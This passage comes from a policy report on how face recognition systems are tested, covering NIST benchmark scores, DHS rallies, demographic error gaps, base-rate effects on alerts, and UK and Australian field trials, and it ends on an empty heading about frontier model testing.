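Under this wording, a developer could qualify with its best relevant dataset. *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, a critique in a Georgetown law journal, also read the rule as requiring 98% on at least one dataset. But the Virginia Commonwealth’s Attorneys’ Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), written to train prosecutors and police, described the requirement as 98% "across all demographic groups", which is much stricter than the enacted text.

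The NIST results of 2019 show how much the choice of dataset and threshold can matter. True positives are 100% minus the miss rate.

| Algorithm | Photographs and setting | True positives | At least 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-5 | Police portraits, one false positive per 100 searches | 98.8% | Yes |
| Microsoft-5 | Webcam images, same setting | 95.9% | No |
| Microsoft-5 | Wild photographs, same setting | 65.6% | No |
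| Yitu-5 | Police portraits, right person ranked first, threshold of zero | 99.45% | Yes |
| Yitu-5 | Police portraits, one false positive per 1,000 searches | 88.9% | No |

The result depended on which photographs counted as "relevant". Police portraits are clearly relevant to identifying someone in custody, but the wild photographs would be closer to a frame from a shop's security camera, and Microsoft-5 would have failed on those by a wide margin. NIST warned that its low error rates came from "mostly excellent" portraits taken with an attendant present, and that accuracy would fall in other circumstances.

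The state's purchasing officials applied a stricter rule than the law, which let a developer qualify on a single dataset. Under the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), every approved algorithm had reached 98% on at least five datasets in the one-to-one test or three in the one-to-many test. But several of NIST's one-to-many categories consist of police portraits, differing in database size or in the years between photographs. If officials counted these categories separately, an algorithm could have passed on portraits alone. The directive does not list the datasets they used.

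For searches, the directive used how often the software ranked the right person first at a threshold of zero. This measure suits detectives who examine the candidates themselves, and the law did not allow a match as grounds for a search or arrest warrant. But at that threshold the software can return a candidate even if the person sought is not in the database, so a score of 98% does not measure how often it points to an innocent person. A better rule would name the datasets and set limits on the rates of missing the right person and of returning the wrong one.

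The directive was stricter about versions. It approved numbered algorithms, such as idemia-010 and clearviewai-001, and told police to confirm with the supplier that they were using the approved version. The law expired on 1 July 2026. Campus police then came back under an earlier text that bars face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it.

### Names, wider entry and middle courses

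The best argument for aliases is that they let developers enter a difficult test without risking their reputations, while the public still learns how good the technology is as a whole. For example, Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) could report that nearly half of the document checkers in the 2025 rally had done no better than chance. If fear of embarrassment had kept those developers away, the results would have made document checking look much safer than it is.

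A government department choosing a supplier needs to know which developer produced each result. If results appear under aliases, it cannot buy "MTDS 4", however well that system did, or avoid the developer whose software rejected 97% of genuine documents. When an agency deploys one of the tested systems, the public likewise cannot tell how that system scored. Hundreds of algorithms have entered FRVT, which publishes developers' names, so naming need not deter developers once a market is established and customers ask for scores.

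DHS could publish the list of entrants without linking it to the aliases. Suppose 40 companies sell selfie matching and 16 of them each entered one system. Two entrants have named themselves, and six of the other 14 missed a threshold. If a buyer is considering one of the 38 companies that have announced nothing, the chance that it missed a threshold is 6/38, or 16%. If the list shows that the company entered, the chance rises to 6/14, or 43%. The list would also save reporters from having to ask companies whether they took part. After the 2022 rally, Innovatrics had to tell Biometric Update that it had not.

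But a list could undo the protection of the aliases. The eight silent developers that met every threshold would have a stronger reason to come forward, and if they all did, everyone could identify the six that failed. A weak developer that foresaw this might stay away, as it would from a test that published names.

Naming developers after a delay would be easier on them. With a year's delay, a developer could replace poor software before its name appeared, and buyers could still learn something about the company from the old score. But buyers would not have the score during the year when the software was most likely to be on sale. In a test with several phases, the tester could instead keep early results private and name everyone in the final report, as long as it also listed those that dropped out. Otherwise developers could leave after a bad private score, as the 2016 rules allowed.

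Buyers can also get around aliases by requiring bidders to disclose theirs and having DHS confirm them. The research agreements would need to clearly permit this, since Incode believed it could not share its results. Disclosure to buyers would help large agencies more than small police forces, and it would not help the public.

DHS could also regulate only the claims developers make about their results. Any developer that advertised a rally result would have to disclose its aliases in every track it entered and all its scores, including missed thresholds. A developer with poor results could still enter and say nothing. Under this rule, IDEMIA would have had to identify its selfie and document systems, and Incode would have had to mention the fakes it accepted. The rule would discourage some truthful announcements, since a company with one excellent score and one terrible one might choose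 to announce neither.

It is hard to judge from past DHS tests how much aliases encourage entry, because the number of entrants also varies for other reasons. The selfie track had 16 entrants in both the 2025 rally and the demonstration that preceded it, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The document track went from 12 entrants to seven, even though DHS offered anonymity both times.

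## Choosing test data that resembles real use

A police force could install the same software that NIST tested and still see far more errors than the published scores led it to expect. Each score describes how the software performed on NIST's photographs, with a particular database size, mix of people and threshold. A change in any of these can multiply the errors.

### Image quality

NIST's one-to-one test uses four main kinds of photograph. Police portraits and visa photographs show well-posed faces. Border officers photograph travellers with webcams, often in a hurry and sometimes against strong light. The eyes in these photographs are 38 pixels apart on average, compared with 113 in police portraits. Kiosks take photographs without an attendant. Many of these show a face tilted downwards, and some cut off part of the face or include other people in the background.

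Neurotechnology lists the October 2026 results for its algorithm neurotechnology-021, for its best competitor in each category and for the median developer. The last three columns give false non-match rates.

| Photographs compared | False matches allowed | Neurotechnology | Best competitor | Median developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two police portraits | 1 in 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two police portraits, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.23% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
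| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, heads turned 45 degrees or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.96% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.35% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.78% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

At the same false match rate, Neurotechnology's algorithm rejected 17 times as many genuine pairs with kiosk photographs as with police portraits. It rejected few genuine pairs with border photographs taken by an officer, even under a stricter limit on false matches. An attendant who asks people to look at the camera may therefore reduce errors more than a better algorithm would.

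Developers also look more alike when tested on easy photographs. The median error rate is about twice the lowest for police portraits but 17 times the lowest for pairs of border photographs. A buyer who compared products only on police portraits might think they were all good enough for use at a border.

An update can also reduce errors much more on some kinds of images than on others. One developer said its new version made 66.6% fewer errors in searches with side views, but only 6.9% fewer in comparisons of border and kiosk photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025).

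The subjects cooperated in all of these photographs. In NIST's still-image tests, the best evidence on photographs taken without the subject's cooperation comes from the "wild" set in its 2019 report. The table compares two algorithms on three kinds of photograph. It shows first how often each algorithm failed to rank the right person first, and then how often it missed the person at a threshold that allowed one false positive per hundred searches.

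| Algorithm and setting | Police portraits | Webcam images | Wild photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-3, right person not first | 0.3% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| NEC-3, one false positive per 100 searches | 0.4% | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| Yitu-4, right person not first | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Yitu-4, one false positive per 100 searches | 0.7% | 1.7% | 30.6% |

Poor images reduce accuracy much more when the system has to decide by itself. In at least 26% of the wild searches, Yitu-4 ranked the right person first but gave a score too low to count as a match, so an automatic alarm would not have gone off.

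The wild figures can't be used to predict accuracy on street cameras. NIST searched for wild photographs among other wild photographs, but a police watchlist may contain good portraits, which make matching easier. On the other hand, as Oosto objected, even the wild photographs are clearer than much surveillance video. NIST's separate video test, published in 2017, covered people who were not posing for the camera.

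Old photographs have a similar effect to poor ones. NIST enrolled the earliest picture of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones. With one false positive allowed per thousand searches, Microsoft-4 missed 2.7% of people photographed within two years of the first picture and 25.9% after 14 to 18 years. NEC-2's miss rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.7% over the same period. An agency with old photographs could therefore miss far fewer people by choosing the right algorithm or taking new pictures.

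NIST also removes pictures that no algorithm could be expected to match. In 2019, leaving out side views, images that showed no face and images with the wrong identity label reduced how often NEC-2 failed to rank the right person first from 0.31% to 0.13%. In its March 2021 report, NIST adjusted its main results for such images, including tattoos of faces and photographs on the wall behind the subject, which lowered the miss rate of every algorithm. This makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but customers still have to allow for such pictures, which accounted for more than half of NEC-2's failures.

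### Size of the searched database

A larger database affects the two error rates differently. When NIST enlarged its gallery from 640,000 people to 12 million, NEC-2's rate of failing to put the right person first rose only from 0.26% to 0.31%. NIST found that this rate grows roughly as a power of the database size N:

miss rate = a × N^b, with b around 0.06 for some of the more accurate algorithms

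If the same formula held for 300 million people, NEC-2 would fail in about 0.38% of searches. That is an extrapolation to a database 25 times larger than any NIST used, and it applies only to good portraits and a threshold of zero.

False positives grow much faster if the threshold stays the same. For an algorithm that compares the new photograph with each of N people in turn, and whose comparisons are independent:

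false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

If one comparison in 10 million gives a false match, a search of 10,000 people has a 0.1% chance of returning a wrong person. The chance rises to 1% with 100,000 people, 9.5% with a million and 70% with 12 million. To get back to 1% with 12 million people, the operator would have to raise the threshold until about one comparison in 1.2 billion gave a false match, which would also cause more misses.

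The choice of test data can decide whether software is found usable. In a NIST test related to boarding aircraft, only some algorithms from eight developers kept their miss rates below 3% with the larger galleries, according to Biometric Update's *NIST testing suggests best face biometrics algorithms for flight boarding*.

Not every algorithm follows the formula. Some adjust their scores to the database being searched, and others search an index instead of comparing against every entry, which may keep the false positive rate flat as the database grows. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) therefore advises testing one-to-many search separately instead of predicting its performance from one-to-one results.

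### The mix of people

In NIST's December 2019 study of differences between groups, Grother and colleagues ran 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The images came from four US government collections: police portraits, photographs of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs and pictures of travellers entering the country. Only the police portraits had records of race. For the other images, the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

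False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. With the high-quality immigration photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is part of the cause. Rates were higher for women than for men, and higher for children and elderly people than for the middle-aged. Some of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable differences in false positives, so large gaps are not inevitable.

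Miss rates usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three, and which groups had the highest rates depended on the photographs. In police portraits they were Asian people and American Indians. In the lower-quality border photographs they were people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST explains that bad lighting can under-expose dark skin, and that a camera photographs the face at an angle if nobody adjusts it for a very tall or short person. A tester that used only one of these collections would have warned buyers in the other setting about the wrong groups.

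### Comparing groups at one threshold

A border gate or camera usually applies one threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust the threshold for each person. Grother and colleagues criticised most academic studies for instead setting a separate threshold for each group, so that false positive rates were equal, and then comparing false negative rates.

Suppose that at a gate's normal threshold, group A has a false match rate of 0.001% and a false non-match rate of 2%, while group B has rates of 0.1% and 1%. A researcher who raises the threshold for group B until its false match rate is also 0.001% might find that its false non-match rate rises to 4%. The published rates would then be 2% for group A and 4% for group B, which would suggest that the gate wrongly rejects members of group B twice as often. At its normal threshold, the gate wrongly rejects them half as often, but it is 100 times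 as likely to accept an impostor from group B as another member of that group than it is to make the same mistake within group A.

In one-to-many search, the false positive rate also depends on who is in the database, or gallery. NIST gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which comparisons of two different women produce a false match once in 100,000, comparisons of two different men once in 10 million, and comparisons of a woman with a man never. By the formula above, a search for a woman who is not in the gallery returns a wrong person 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the gallery has four times as many men as women.

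NIST's real gallery for this purpose holds photographs of 94,115 women from East Asia, 27,994 from Eastern Europe and 10,675 from West Africa. NIST sets each threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a match. In one result, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the Eastern European rate, or roughly 40% of searches. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the Eastern European rate.

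Much of the large difference between these two factors comes from the gallery, which has 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but only 0.38 times as many West African women. Dividing the factors by those ratios, as NIST does to estimate the rate per comparison, gives about 60 and 50. NIST therefore warns that its false positive table can't be generalised to other galleries. A Nigerian agency searching a Nigerian database should expect a much higher false positive rate for West African women than the table suggests.

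### Setting the threshold

NIST sets thresholds using its own data, but a new customer may have no data and often accepts the supplier's recommended threshold. The supplier may have calculated that threshold on a different population. If the customer's population produces ten times as many false positives, a threshold meant to allow one per thousand searches will allow about one per hundred.

Upgrading to a better algorithm could also increase errors if the customer keeps the old match threshold, because the meaning of a similarity score often changes between versions of the same product. Scales also differ between developers, with some scoring from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. A score of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% probability that two photographs show the same person.

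NIST advises setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. This protects that group, but the system then misses more people in every group. The increase can be large. In NIST's 2019 report, NEC-3's miss rate rose slowly as the threshold went up, until the system was making about one false positive per 400 searches. It then climbed quickly, reaching 7.9% at one false positive per 1,000 searches. At that rate, all but two of the leading algorithms shown had miss rates above 10%. At such strict settings, the remaining false positives include twins, lookalikes and people whom the police had enrolled under two identities.

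Algorithms have improved since then. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* reports that, in a gallery of 12 million people, its algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.13% of searches. It missed the right person in 0.65% of searches when NIST set the threshold to allow three false positives per thousand. The threshold still made misses five times as common, but the initial rate was much lower than before. The best competitor missed 0.12% at the same setting.

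### Why most alerts can be false

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alerts if nearly everyone who passes a camera is innocent. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on a watchlist. The system detects 90% of those on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- true alerts = 10 × 90% = 9
- false alerts = 99,990 × 0.1% = about 100
- share of alerts that are true = 9 / (9 + 100) = about 8%

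The supplier could truthfully call this system 99.9% accurate, since it classifies all but about 101 of the 100,000 people correctly, but an officer who stopped everyone it flagged would be wrong 11 times out of 12. The next table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time.

| Change | On the watchlist | Detected | Wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
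| None | 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Poorer images | 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Higher threshold | 10 | 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| More wanted people in the crowd | 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |

The first and last rows describe the same software at the same threshold. Laboratory testing cannot establish how many wanted people are in a crowd, so a police force cannot predict from a technology test alone how many of its alerts will be right.

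When error rates differ between groups, some groups face more mistaken stops than others. If a tenth of 100,000 passers-by belong to a group with a false positive rate of 1%, and the rate for everyone else is 0.1%, that group receives about 100 false alerts and everyone else about 90, so a tenth of the crowd would face more than half of the mistaken stops.

### The Oxford criticism and NIST's reply

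Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), of the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that NIST's scores give a false picture of how face recognition works in practice, because the benchmark images are too good, the databases are too small and the people are not representative. They objected to using accuracy figures as high as 99.95% to justify cameras in streets and shops, and cited a review of the London police's trials that could confirm only eight of 42 matches.

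NIST answered them by name in December 2025. It accepted that it does not have images with every possible defect, and that poor photographs lead to more missed matches. But it disagreed that high error rates appear only with bad pictures, because false positive rates differ widely between groups even in good portraits. In its figures for one algorithm from Innovatrics, photos of two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 falsely matched in about one in 16,000 comparisons, compared with about one in 72 for two Nigerian women over 65. Poor images might increase or reduce these differences, depending on the algorithm.

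NIST has the stronger argument about false positives, but its reply offers little reassurance to anyone buying a system, because it means that better cameras would not remove the unfairness. The two sides largely agree about misses.

The complaint about image quality applies partly to the test itself, because NIST's main tracks contain no footage of crowds in the rain, which a buyer of street cameras needs. But Canmetin and colleagues mention only police portraits and webcam images, and leave out the kiosk photographs on which the median developer now fails 13% of the time. Readers who know only the 99.95% figure have usually heard it from someone who picked the easiest category. In August 2026, for example, IDEMIA Public Security described searches of police portraits and of visa and border photographs as the benchmark's two most operationally significant scenarios. That may be true for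 its government customers, but most of those pictures are taken with an officer or attendant present.

Whether their point about size holds depends on how the system is used. Some companies search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet, and a test on NIST's gallery of 12 million cannot show how many false positives those searches produce. Street camera systems, however, compare passers-by with a watchlist that is usually far smaller, so in this respect the benchmark is harder than real use.

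Their main example of unrepresentative data is from a different test, by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which under-represented people aged 12 to 18 and left out younger children. NIST's one-to-many comparison of groups has a similar gap, since it includes only adults and does not separate them by age. This fault in the test data is serious if police use the software on teenagers, because the 2019 study found more false positives among children.

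Canmetin and colleagues want realistic benchmarks, legal minimums for accuracy in high-stakes uses, and secure access to data from real deployments for independent researchers. NIST puts more responsibility on the system's owner. Grother and colleagues wrote that it is "incumbent upon the system owner to know their algorithm", and advised owners to measure its performance on their own images, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory.

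An owner can measure false positives by running a large batch of photographs of people known not to be in the database and counting the matches. If 3,000 independent searches produce none, the owner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Checking eight groups separately would take 24,000 photographs. A border agency has that many, but a small police force may not. Measuring misses is harder because the owner needs pictures from its own cameras of people whose identities it already knows.

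## Checking scores with volunteers and in real use

The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (2022), which staffs the DHS test facility in Maryland, told the state's legislature that technology tests cannot reveal when a camera fails to find the faces of people with darker skin. These tests also don't cover situations where a crowd hides a short person from the camera, an officer misjudges an alert or a passer-by never looks up. Scenario and operational tests can expose such problems, although in real use the tester often can't tell who walked past or what caused an error.

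### Cameras and algorithms at a mock checkpoint

In autumn 2022 DHS set up a mock airport checkpoint for its Biometric Technology Rally and recruited 575 volunteers. They walked through in groups, while people who had opted out of face recognition passed on either side. Four camera systems and ten matching algorithms made 40 combinations. The target was to identify at least 95% of people in groups of two and four, in under three seconds each, according to Federal News Network's *DHS S&T concludes facial recognition can work for small groups*.

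Only 17 of the 40 combinations met the identification target. The best identified 97.4% of people, short of DHS's stricter goal of 99%. But when the camera had captured a good image, 31 combinations matched more than 99% of people, Defense Daily reported. At least 14 combinations therefore missed the identification target even though their algorithms were highly accurate on good images.

The two components multiply:

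share identified = share photographed well enough × share of those people matched

Suppose a camera gets usable pictures of 95% of people and the algorithm matches 99% of those. The system identifies 94% of people and misses the target. A perfect algorithm would raise this only to 95%, but a camera that captured 99% of people would raise it to 98%. DHS attributed 97% of the errors in its 2022 rally to the cameras (Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*). In the 2021 rally, which focused on people wearing masks, about three quarters of errors arose when the camera took the picture (Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*).

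Some cameras did not photograph everyone in a group, and others took badly exposed pictures, especially of people with dark skin. About 26 combinations identified 95% of volunteers with medium skin tones, but only nine did so for every skin tone, according to Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023).

The evidence is narrower than it looks, because the 40 combinations included only four cameras, each paired with ten algorithms. If two of the cameras had been poor, at most 20 combinations could have passed, however good the algorithms were. The cameras were also a selected group. DHS had accepted six systems, but one maker dropped out before installation and another during it. If they left because their cameras were performing poorly, the cameras on the market were worse on average than those in the results.

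### What London's 42 alerts can show

London's Metropolitan Police tried out live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019, using street cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the last six trials, which they observed from the control room and the street. They could analyse 42 alerts:

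- Officers dismissed 16 as not credible.
- They tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four, usually in the crowd.
- Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

These are the eight matches out of 42 that Canmetin and colleagues cited against laboratory scores. But Fussey and Murray warn in a footnote that eight is only the number they could verify. Nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 42 people, because officers dismissed 16 alerts and lost four people. The share of correct alerts could therefore be between 8/42 (19%) and 28/42 (67%). The upper figure would require officers to have been wrong to dismiss all 16 alerts. If they dismissed only false alerts, and the alerts for the four people they lost were correct as often as those for the people they stopped, the share would be about 23%.

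The trials also tested the officers' judgment, which laboratory scores don't measure. Officers judged the 22 alerts believable enough to stop someone in the street, and they were wrong about 14 of them. Fussey and Murray criticised a presumption in favour of intervening. Human review prevented some mistaken stops, but it was a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

None of this shows how well the system recognised wanted people. When few people in a crowd are wanted, most alerts can be false even if the software rarely misses a wanted person. The 42 alerts also leave out any wanted people the system missed.

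### Volunteers in a real crowd

To measure how often a facial recognition system misses people, a tester has to know who walked past the cameras. For the *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, recruited 405 people, most of them through agencies for film extras, along with police cadets as young as 12. They joined the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Most walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff scanned their badges after each walk.

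NPL saved the video and replayed it through the NEC software that both forces used, because putting the volunteers on the live watchlist would have set off alerts that interrupted the police operation. In one replay, the watchlist contained the volunteers and about 178,000 police photographs, so a volunteer's walk without a correct alert counted as a miss. In the other, it contained only the police photographs, so any alert for a volunteer was false.

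| Threshold | Walks recognised | False alerts, 178,000 photographs | Expected false alerts, 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | None | Under 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Under 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 1 in 1,500 |

The last column is the one before it divided by 17.8, the ratio between the sizes of the two watchlists. NPL's headline figures are that the software recognised 89% of people and falsely flagged one in 6,000. Earlier versions had recognised about 72% and falsely flagged about one in 1,000, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000. The 89% depends on face detection settings that NPL loosened for the London video after a first run. A police force could use the same settings, but NPL tried them out on the video it was scoring, so some of the four-point gain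 from loosening them might not recur on another street.

The study also allows a rare comparison between stored photographs and street video of the same people, using the same matching algorithm. In about 4,000 searches with still photographs, the software ranked the right person first every time. Those searches had no threshold, but only 13 of the correct matches scored below 0.653, so even a threshold at that level, stricter than the one used on the street, would have kept more than 99% of them. Most of the 11-point gap must therefore come from the conditions in which the cameras captured the faces. The photographers had retaken pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes, which isn't possible with a passing crowd.

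Crowding was one of those conditions. The software recognised 91% of walks when up to 70 people a minute were coming towards the cameras, and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day it recognised 91% of walks by people taller than 170 centimetres but 77% by shorter people, probably because others blocked the view. Many of the shorter volunteers were cadets, nearly all of whom came that day, so NPL could not fully separate the effect of age from that of the crowd.

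Even this test was easier than police work. The weather was sunny, and the watchlist photographs of the volunteers were at most two days old. The volunteers were also told to walk through the cameras' field of view and not to look down at their phones, whereas a wanted person may avoid the cameras or look down.

### The same video and a different street

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) later replayed the 2022 video through software from Corsight, an Israeli company. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that at a threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognised 89% of walks, the same share as NEC's. With a watchlist of 18,000, NPL expected one false alert per 5,700 people. NEC's software had its lowest recognition rate on 16 July (83%) and Corsight's on 7 July (84%), so a tester with video from only one of those days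 would have preferred the product that did worse on the other.

Replaying video is cheap and tests every product on the same crowd. The cameras, streets and 400 or so volunteers also stay the same, so NPL classes the replay as a technology test even though the video was filmed on the street.

Essex Police used a Corsight facial recognition system in the field. In a University of Cambridge study for the force, 188 actors passed cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford, and the system correctly identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The force has paused its use of the technology, which it last deployed in August 2025 (Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*).

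The 40-point gap between the two tests may reflect differences in software versions, cameras, thresholds or watchlists, so it doesn't show that the laboratory figure was wrong. Even so, the results mean that a buyer can't expect the product to score 89% on every street. Essex Police (2026) listed DHS results for Corsight's algorithm from July 2022 among the evidence in its equality assessment. The supplier had provided those results during procurement, but such evidence can't replace a local test.

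### Searches of police photographs

Police also search stored photographs after a crime. In 2025 NPL tested the German company Cognitec's software, which is used to search Britain's Police National Database. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes this technology test, which used the still photographs from 2022 and a database of about 180,000. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches. The next table shows the results with a threshold.

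| Threshold | Right person missed | Searches for absent people that returned a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | None |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 9.9% for Black women. There were too few errors for White people to estimate the ratio between groups precisely, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

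The police had earlier drawn a more reassuring conclusion from the 2022 photographs. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, from the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, stated that the NEC software showed no demographic variation in searches of still photographs. This was true for the only measure NPL had scored there, whether the right person came first when that person was in the database. But in the same study, when NPL removed the volunteers' own pictures, 17 people still had a match scoring 0.56 or more. Of those, 11 were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for only about a quarter of the searches.

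A false match in such a search does more harm to the person in the database, who may become a suspect, than to the unknown person in the photograph. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says that the police are confident that training and working practices protect the public from the bias, and that ministers have asked the police inspectorate to examine this. NPL did not test whether reviewers catch the errors. The London trials give some reason to doubt that they do, though officers there had to decide quickly, and detectives with a stored photograph have more time.

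The British figures therefore don't contradict one another, because they are shares of different things.

| Evidence | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| London trials, 2018–19 | 19% | Alerts that officers confirmed as correct |
| NPL street video, NEC and Corsight | 89% | Walks by listed volunteers that the software recognised |
| Cambridge study in Essex | About 50% | Listed actors whom the system identified |
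| NPL test of the police database software | 99.9% | Searches with good photographs that ranked the right person first |

### Counting the people a system missed

A police force can check its false alerts by asking the people flagged who they are, but it has no record of the wanted people its cameras miss. Suppose a camera correctly flags eight wanted people in a day. The police log would be the same whether nine wanted people had walked past and the camera missed one, or 16 had and it missed half.

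Sending in volunteers solves this problem, but volunteers cooperate and wanted people may not. An alternative is to run a second, independent check on the same crowd, such as by using officers who know the wanted people by sight. If the camera flags 40 wanted people and the officers spot 30, including 24 the camera also flagged, then the camera caught 80% of the people the officers spotted. If it caught the same share of all the wanted people present, there were about 50 and it missed about ten. The true number of misses would probably be higher, because a hat or a lowered head makes a person harder for both the officers and the camera to recognize.

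Passport gates have the opposite problem. If the gate wrongly rejects a traveller, they go to an officer, who can record the mistake, but an impostor it accepts simply walks away. In both settings, testers have to search for the errors that nobody reports.

### Australia's age checks

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial also relied on volunteer developers. The government commissioned it before banning under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms, and a British company, the Age Check Certification Scheme, ran it. The final report, published in September 2025, covered more than 60 technologies from 48 providers. It concluded that age checks could work privately and effectively in Australia, although no single method suited every purpose.

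That supports a claim about what willing providers can do. It is weaker evidence about the ban, because the platforms choose which methods to use and children try to get round them. Preliminary results, which the broadcaster ABC reported in June 2025, showed that face scans estimated age to within 18 months in only 85% of cases. Even an error well within that margin can let a 15-year-old pass as 16.

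The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that platforms acted on a large scale, but like a count of police alerts, it doesn't show how many of the accounts belonged to adults or how many children the checks missed. Many children also had several accounts. The figure therefore neither confirms nor refutes the trial's findings on accuracy. A survey of a random sample of under-16s would be a better test, though some might not admit to having an account.

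### Three steps for a buyer

In March 2022 Maryland's legislature was considering a bill on face recognition, and the Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory advised a sequence for choosing a system:

1. Shortlist suppliers by their NIST scores.
2. Put the shortlisted products through a scenario test, with images, database sizes and a mix of people like those the state would have in practice.
3. Choose the supplier on the results of that test.

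The buyer should then confirm that it is buying the version that was tested. The laboratory added that the test data must stay secret from developers, and that legislators have to decide how large a difference between groups is unfair, because statistics cannot determine this.

The laboratory specialises in scenario tests, so it had an interest in recommending them, but the rally results support its recommendation. NIST scores are a cheap way to eliminate weak algorithms. After that, the results suggest that a buyer of a walk-through system will probably learn more by spending money on comparing cameras than on comparing the remaining algorithms. A police force that only searches existing photographs has no camera to choose, so it should test with its own pictures.

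The shortlist leaves out every product whose maker did not enter NIST's test. A buyer with a good reason to consider such a product could start it at the second step.

### How many trials are enough

The laboratory says that a scenario test typically needs hundreds of volunteers, and a short calculation shows why. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

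(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is approximately 3/n

If 300 trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At a gate with 50,000 travellers a day, that would mean about 500 errors daily. The next table gives the number of trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below a given limit.

| Limit on the error rate | If no errors occur | If one occurs | If three occur |
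|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 155 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,750 |

Planning for the smallest number of trials is risky. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% is within a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error, so a buyer that required zero errors would usually reject it. The buyer should fix the number of trials and the permitted errors in advance, because a buyer that keeps adding trials until the result looks good is selecting a lucky score.

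The trials also have to be independent, and ten walks by one person are not independent. In NPL's test of Corsight's software, the volunteers made 3,988 walks. If these had been independent, the recognition rate of 89% would have had a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. NPL calculated a rate for each person first and reports a standard error of 0.9 points, which is what only about 1,200 independent walks would give. Recruiting more people would therefore have reduced the uncertainty more than asking the same people to walk again.

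Small groups are the hardest to check. NPL's volunteers included 60 Black women. Even if none of them had set off a false alert with the full watchlist, the true share of Black women who would could have been as high as 5%. In the NEC test, the software recognised 83% of Black women's walks and 90% of everyone else's. The p-value was 0.051, above the conventional limit of 0.05, so NPL did not count the difference as statistically significant and judged the system equitable on this measure.

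Under that rule, a system is more likely to pass a smaller test, because larger gaps can arise by chance. A stricter tester would set the largest acceptable gap beforehand and require enough volunteers to show that the real gap is smaller.

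## Who takes part in frontier model testing, and on what terms

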